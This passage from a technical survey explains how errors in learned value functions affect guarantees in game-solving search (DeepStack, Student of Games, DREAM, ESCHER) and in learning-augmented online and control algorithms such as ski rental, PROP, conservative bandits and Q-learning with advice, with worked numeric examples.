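Here T is the number of CFR iterations in each solve, ε bounds the total error of the network's values for the opponent's hands, and k and j are constants that depend on the game and where the search stops. The first solve adds jε to the bound. Each re-solving step adds up to 2jε, because the network's error affects both the new solution and the limits the program carries over from the previous one.

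The table shows the bound for three re-solving steps and ε = 0.01, with k and j set to 1 for illustration. Their actual values are usually much larger.

| Iterations per solve | Search term | Value-error term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.074 |

Running more iterations cannot remove the second term because CFR uses the network's values in every iteration. Over T iterations, the errors can add up to a regret proportional to Tε, so the average regret can still contain a term proportional to ε. CFR finds an accurate solution to a slightly different game, where the network's values are the true payoffs. As with a critic that replaces part of the return, only a better value function or a deeper search can reduce this error.

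DeepStack beat professional players over 44,000 hands, but the version that played did not meet all the conditions of the theorem. To act quickly, it considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. It also carried over the opponent's values from self-play, while the theorem assumes values against a best response. In preliminary tests on smaller games, the self-play values generally gave less exploitable strategies than the best-response values did.

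*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. Its algorithm starts with a small search tree and adds the most relevant positions as it runs. The guarantee has the same structure as before. Under conditions on how the tree grows, the exploitability is at most a term of order 1/√T plus a term for the value function's error. The algorithm converges to an equilibrium if the values at the edge of the tree are exactly optimal.

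In Leduc poker, the exploitability of Student of Games fell with longer network training and with more search during play, which are the two ways of reducing the bound. Learned values at the edge of a search are still used, for example in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026). However, small games may be a harsh test of these values, since *BluffJAX* (2026) suggests that cutting off Leduc's shallow tree may exaggerate their errors.

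### Why the biased estimate can win

If DREAM's variance of 46 million in phantom tic-tac-toe were all noise, it would take an average of 4.6 billion samples to reduce the standard error of a regret estimate to 0.1. With fewer samples, a learned value that gave regrets with a constant error of 0.1 would be more accurate. DREAM's estimates are unbiased, but a training run may be too short to benefit from that.

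The same calculation for Ablation 1, which has a variance of 41, gives only 4,100 samples. This suggests that a method could avoid most of the noise and still use observed payoffs to correct its values.

Xu and colleagues keep DREAM's correction but leave out the reach weight, so the network learns ordinary advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. They did not use ESCHER's estimator because it needs accurate values, which take a long time to train. Their method amounts to a version of CFR that weights the iterations differently in each information set.

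The new method reduced exploitability faster than DREAM in most of the eight games tested. Xu and colleagues also trained the methods on flop hold'em, a larger poker game, and played 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents. DREAM lost an average of 2.0 ± 3.1 chips, while the two versions of the new method won an average of 11.6 and 11.3.

The new method also uses faster variants of CFR, so the gains do not come from the estimator alone. It trains each regret network on the previous network's output plus new samples, so errors in the total regret can carry over between iterations. Removing any of the three components made the results worse in tests on four games.

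### Wins and exploitability

McAleer and colleagues could not compute exploitability in their large games, so they tested ESCHER in matches against particular opponents. ESCHER won, but those wins are weak evidence of how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock beats one that always plays scissors, but an opponent who plays paper beats it every time.

Later studies also have difficulty measuring exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact exploitability only for games with up to about 100,000 information sets. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) compares search methods that use learned values by each method's win rate in its worst matchup against the others, a measure it calls "a very limited approximation of exploitability".

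In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with about 6 to 27 million information sets. They compared ESCHER with six other learning methods, trying 50 settings of each method on each game. They then retrained the best five settings with new random seeds, for 10 million steps each.

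ESCHER was "uniformly noncompetitive". The best results came from three policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which estimated advantages with λ = 0.95, so their critics could bias the updates too. A biased learned value therefore cannot be the whole reason for ESCHER's poor results. Rudolph and colleagues point to its uniform sampling, which makes it hard to visit enough of the important positions.

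Earlier work often dismissed ordinary policy gradients for such games. Rudolph and colleagues found that these methods needed an unusually strong bonus for random play. Average results were best with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while common software libraries use 0.01 or less.

Even these methods were far from equilibrium. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, had an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1. Ordinary CFR, which goes through the entire game in each iteration, reached 0.011 after 512 iterations.

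Rudolph and colleagues warn that longer training or different settings could change the ranking, and that four of their five games are similar to each other. They did not test DREAM, and Xu and colleagues did not test ESCHER, so neither study settles whether ESCHER's biased estimates produce less exploitable strategies than DREAM's noisy ones in a large game.

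## Switching between a learned value function and a robust policy

The bandit and game algorithms described so far use learned values inside the procedure that has the guarantee. Another design takes suggested actions from a learned value function and from a separate robust policy with a proven worst-case limit, and uses a rule to set how far to follow each.

Researchers judge such a rule by three properties of its cost ratio, which compares its cost with the best possible in hindsight:

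- Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exactly right. (It has nothing to do with statistical consistency.)
- Robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions, however wrong.
- Smoothness is how gradually the ratio rises as the prediction error grows.

### Ski rental

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If skis cost 100, the skier pays at most 199 when the best possible cost is 100, which is less than twice as much.

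*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) adds a forecast of the season's length. Its rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ. The table shows the total cost for b = 100 and λ = 0.5, where "long" means a forecast of at least 100 days.

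| Forecast | Actual days | Best possible | Obey the forecast | λ = 0.5 | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 100 | 100 | 149 | 199 |
| Long | 50 | 50 | 100 | 149 | 50 |
| Long | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Short | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 299 | 199 |

In general, the consistency is 1 + λ and the robustness is 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the skier knows before the season starts that they will pay at most 1.5 times the best cost if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. Under the rule without a forecast, they pay at most 2 times the best cost.

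*Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that no deterministic rule has a better trade-off when b is large. Choosing the purchase day at random helps. The best expected ratio without a forecast is then about 1.58, and the randomised rule by Kumar and colleagues has an expected ratio of about 1.27 with a perfect forecast and about 2.54 with the worst one.

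Tossing a coin once to decide whether to follow the forecast is much worse. In the last row of the table, the expected cost would be about 5,100 and would grow with the length of the season. Zhao and colleagues also note that the skier has to choose λ before learning how wrong the forecast is. To adjust their trust in the forecast, the skier would need evidence of its error before making the decision.

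### Small forecast errors

At λ = 0.5, the ski-rental ratio is at most 1.5 + 2 × (forecast error in days)/(best possible cost), and never more than 3. An error of 10% of the best possible cost raises the bound only from 1.5 to 1.7.

Other algorithms lose their advantage when the prediction is even slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) calls such algorithms brittle and gives the example of searching for a target on an infinite line. Without a prediction, the searcher alternates directions, doubling the distance each time, and walks at most nine times the distance to the target. An algorithm with the best possible trade-off scales these trips so that one of them ends exactly at the predicted position. If the predicted position is 100 metres away and the target is there, the searcher walks about 300 metres. If the target is at 101 metres,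 the searcher turns back one metre short, explores 200 metres on the other side and walks about 900 metres in total.

Benomar and Perchet fix this by increasing the predicted distance by a random amount. With an average increase of 50%, the expected ratio is at most 4 for a perfect prediction and about 4.2 for the target at 101 metres. The worst-case ratio is still 9. For ski rental, they show that a rule can be smoother without losing consistency or robustness, but the smoothest version performs worse on average when forecasts are usually right.

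Consistency and robustness also describe a rule only at its worst forecast, so the rule can be riskier than necessary at others. With a short forecast and λ = 0.5, the skier waits until day 200 to buy. Buying on day 100 would cost the same if the forecast were exactly right, and it would lower the worst ratio from 3 to 2. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, look for rules with the best trade-off at every forecast value. They measure the gain by the product of the consistency and robustness ratios, which improves by a factor of up to (1 + 1/λ)/2, or 1.5 here.

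However, buying earlier makes small forecast errors more expensive. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 105, buying on day 100 costs 199, while waiting until day 200 costs 105. The same paper therefore also considers the worst ratio over all errors up to a chosen size. It designs an algorithm with the best trade-off under this measure for one-max search, the problem of deciding when to accept a price from a sequence of offers.

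### Following advice some of the time

In a task with many decisions, an algorithm can follow advice for some of them and ignore it for others. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies advice that suggests an action at every step. Each suggestion is bad with a fixed probability, and an adversary chooses the bad ones. The paper's method starts from a standard randomised algorithm. It takes the suggestion with probability τ, provided the standard algorithm could have made the same choice. Otherwise, it acts as the standard algorithm would.

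One application is caching, where a computer must decide which page to remove from fast memory to make room for another. With room for 100 pages, the guaranteed ratio is about 10.4 without advice. With advice and τ = 0.5, it is 4 if all the advice is good and about 20.7 if all of it is bad.

A page removed by mistake can be loaded again, which limits the damage from one bad suggestion. Dallot and colleagues consider their model less suitable for one-time decisions such as ski rental. The model measures how often the advice is bad, but not how large each error is.

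### PROP

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, combine a learned value function with a robust policy in control tasks of T steps, where costs and dynamics can change over time. The agent goes through the task only once. Here Q(s, a) is the expected remaining cost, so lower values are better. At each step, their algorithm, PROP (projection pursuit policy), does the following:

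1. It finds the action with the lowest learned Q value.
2. It asks the robust policy for its action.
3. It sets a budget R, the furthest it may move from the robust action.
4. It plays the learned action if that is within the budget. Otherwise it moves a distance R from the robust action towards the learned one.

For example, if the robust policy runs a heater at 40% power, the learned action is 70% and the budget is 10 percentage points, PROP sets the power to 50%. When there are only a few separate actions, PROP blends the probabilities of choosing them.

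If PROP can see only the proposed actions, it moves a fixed fraction w of the way from the robust action to the learned one. Its cost ratio is then at most

- 1 plus a term of order (1 − w)γ if the learned values are exact;
- ROB plus a term of order wγ for any learned values.

Here γ is the size of the action space and ROB is the robust policy's worst ratio. With w = 0.5, PROP stays halfway between the two policies' actions for the whole task, even if thousands of steps have shown which policy is better. The extra cost can therefore grow in proportion to T.

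Li and colleagues prove that PROP with a fixed fraction cannot improve on both bounds at once. The proof does not cover other algorithms that receive only the proposed actions, such as one that adjusts the fraction based on observed costs.

### A budget that depends on observed costs

If PROP can also see the Q values, it can check them against what happens. It uses the temporal-difference error, here with costs in place of rewards. If the learned values predict a remaining cost of 100, the agent pays 3 and the new prediction is 99, the error is 2. The budget is

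R = (distance between the two actions) − (β/L) × (sum of temporal-difference errors so far),

or zero if this is negative. L limits how quickly the learned Q values change with the action, and β sets how strongly the budget reacts to errors. Suppose β/L is 0.1 and the two actions are 0.5 apart. A total error of 2 reduces the budget from 0.5 to 0.3. At a total of 5, the budget is zero and PROP plays the robust action.

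While PROP follows the advice completely, these errors sum to the cost so far plus the predicted remaining cost, minus the total predicted at the start. PROP is therefore checking whether the updated estimate of the total cost exceeds the original one.

Li and colleagues prove that, for some β, this version has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of ROB plus a term that approaches zero as T grows. The extra term shrinks because PROP can lose only a limited amount before the overrun makes it switch to the robust policy. If that loss is 50 and the best policy has a cost of 1 per step, the loss adds 0.5 to the ratio over 100 steps but only 0.005 over 10,000.

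In tests on a simulated robot that follows an unknown path, PROP earned the highest average reward with β between about 5 and 25. The learned policy did not converge when used alone because its exploration made the robot unstable. In another test, the average disturbance changed sign after 700 episodes, and PROP's rewards recovered quickly with a suitable β.

### What the PROP bounds assume

The proofs assume Lipschitz costs, meaning that the cost changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state or action. Many safety limits violate this assumption. If a power line trips at 100 megawatts and the robust policy runs it at 99.9, an action that adds 0.2 megawatts can cause a blackout.

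The robust policy must also recover from disturbances quickly enough that the total later effect of a deviation is at most a constant multiple of its size. If a deviation shrinks by 10% at every step, its effects add up to at most ten times the initial deviation. Li and colleagues show that a standard controller for linear systems has this property under suitable conditions.

Another assumption, stated only in the proof, is that the error in the learned Q values is bounded by a constant that does not grow with T. Li and colleagues derive this bound from finite costs, but an error of 1 per step can still add up to T. Without the bound, the learned values can be badly wrong even when the temporal-difference error is zero.

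For example, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and action A costs 1 per step while action B costs 0.1. The learned values correctly predict the cost of A but wrongly predict that B costs 2 per step. PROP therefore always plays A, and because the observed costs match the predictions, the budget never shrinks. PROP incurs a total cost of 1,000, while a robust policy that always plays B would incur 100. PROP never tries B, so the observed costs don't reveal the error.

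Random events cause the opposite problem, because they can shrink the budget even when the values are exact. The temporal-difference errors then average zero, which the consistency proof relies on. But a positive sum of errors reduces the budget, while a negative sum has no effect once PROP follows the advice completely. If chance changes the expected total cost by +1 or −1 at each step, the sum after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10. With β/L = 0.1 and actions 0.5 apart, there is then about a 31% chance that the budget is zero even though the values are exact. A smaller β makes these false alarms rarer but delays the response to real errors.

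### An action that cannot be undone

Switching to the robust policy helps only if that policy can still do well from the current state. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and the robust policy has a loss of 1 per step, the lowest possible. At the first step, the learned value function predicts a loss of 0.5 per step beyond a one-way door, so going through looks best. In fact, every action beyond the door has a loss of 10 per step.

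PROP has no temporal-difference errors at the first step, so its budget equals the full distance between the two actions and it goes through the door. Even if the learned values become exact immediately afterwards and the budget drops to zero, the robust policy also incurs a loss of 10 per step from then on. The total loss is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the ratio stays near 10 however long the task lasts.

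This does not contradict the theorem, because no policy can recover from going through the door. But it means the guarantee does not cover tasks with permanent damage. A fixed fraction of w = 0.1 would not help much either, because PROP would go through the door with probability 0.1 at each step, which gives about a 65% chance of having done so within ten steps.

### Exploring with saved reward

Conservative bandits, a 2016 formulation by Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári, limit the agent's loss before it takes a risk. The agent has a baseline action with a known average reward. Its total reward must always be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then.

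Suppose the baseline gives a reward of 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the agent's total reward must average at least 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds a surplus of 0.05. An untested action might give no reward, so the agent can try one only if its total would still meet the minimum in that case. After nine baseline rounds the total is 4.5, which is exactly the minimum for ten rounds, so the agent can try another action in round ten. If that action gives no reward, the agent needs nine more baseline rounds before the next trial.

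When rewards are random, the agent values earlier trials at a lower confidence bound on their average reward, so one lucky result does not allow much exploration. As evidence builds that an action is good, its bound rises and the agent can explore more often. A learned value function can choose which action to try next. Poor choices slow learning but do not break the guarantee, because the agent explores only when the reward it has already saved can offset the possible loss. Jiang and Li instead use existing data and confidence bounds to decide whether to replace a policy.

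The same principle would protect the agent from the one-way door if the agent knew how much damage going through could do. If the total loss may rise by 10%, it can be at most 1,100 over the 1,000 steps. Going through the door could add 9 to the loss for every remaining step, so the agent could risk it only in the last 11 steps. Ordinary conservative bandits assume that a bad choice affects only one round, but an agent in a sequential task must count all the later consequences against the allowed increase.

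Operating a battery has a similar irreversible cost, because wear today reduces what the battery can earn later. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) uses a prediction of the future revenue lost per unit of wear. If the prediction is 100, a day's operation that earns 250 and causes 2 units of wear has a net value of 50.

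Their algorithm guarantees a total reward within a factor of 1 + ε of what following the advice, rather than the robust policy, would earn. It acts as robustly as possible within that limit. A smaller ε leaves less room to protect against bad advice.

### Q-learning with advice

Exploration can also correct learned values directly. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, study tasks with finitely many states and actions, repeated over many episodes. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from observed rewards and next states. The agent also receives predictions of the optimal Q values before it starts. Here Q is again the expected reward, so higher values are better.

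The main condition, called distillation, requires that the predicted value of the best action is not too low in any state. A relaxed version requires this only for some nearly best action. Other predictions may be wrong, and the regret bound depends on how many of them make a worse action look at least as good as the best one.

Predictions that are accurate for most actions may not reduce regret if they are wrong for the best one. Suppose a single decision has 100 actions, of which the best has a mean reward of 1 and the others 0.995. If the prediction is 0.995 for every action, only one prediction is wrong, but the predictions don't help the agent find the best action. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order 100/0.005 = 20,000, the same as without predictions. If the only wrong prediction is for an inferior action, the regret is of order 1/0.005 = 200.

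In the algorithm for a single repeated decision, the direction of a prediction's error matters. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each action's average reward, replaces any prediction outside its interval with the nearest end, and plays the action with the highest resulting value. If a prediction is too high, the agent plays that action and the data bring the value down. But if the best action's prediction is too low, the agent might never play it and so never discover the error.

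To protect against this, the agent ignores the predictions for the first λT of its T rounds and explores in the usual way. With A actions, the regret is then of order √(TA/λ) for arbitrary predictions and √(GT) + √(λAT) for predictions that satisfy the distillation condition, where G is the number of inferior actions that look at least as good as the best one.

For 100 actions and a million rounds, the usual rate is 10,000. With λ = 0.01, it falls to 1,000 if the predictions are good and G is zero, but the worst case rises to 100,000. Four misleading actions would raise the 1,000 to 3,000. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

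The predictions here are of average rewards, so random variation in the rewards does not count as prediction error, whereas it did for the loss predictions in adversarial bandits.

In tasks with several steps, an error in one state's value also affects the values of earlier states. Golowich and Moitra therefore use a more complicated correction and allow exploration to end at different times in different states. They did not try to minimise the bound's dependence on H, the number of steps per episode. For good predictions, the exploration term is of order √(λSATH¹⁰), where S is the number of states and T now counts steps across all episodes. The best rate without predictions is √(SATH²). With ten steps per episode, the exploration term is smaller than this only if λ is below 10⁻⁸, so the proven benefit appears only after a very large number of steps.
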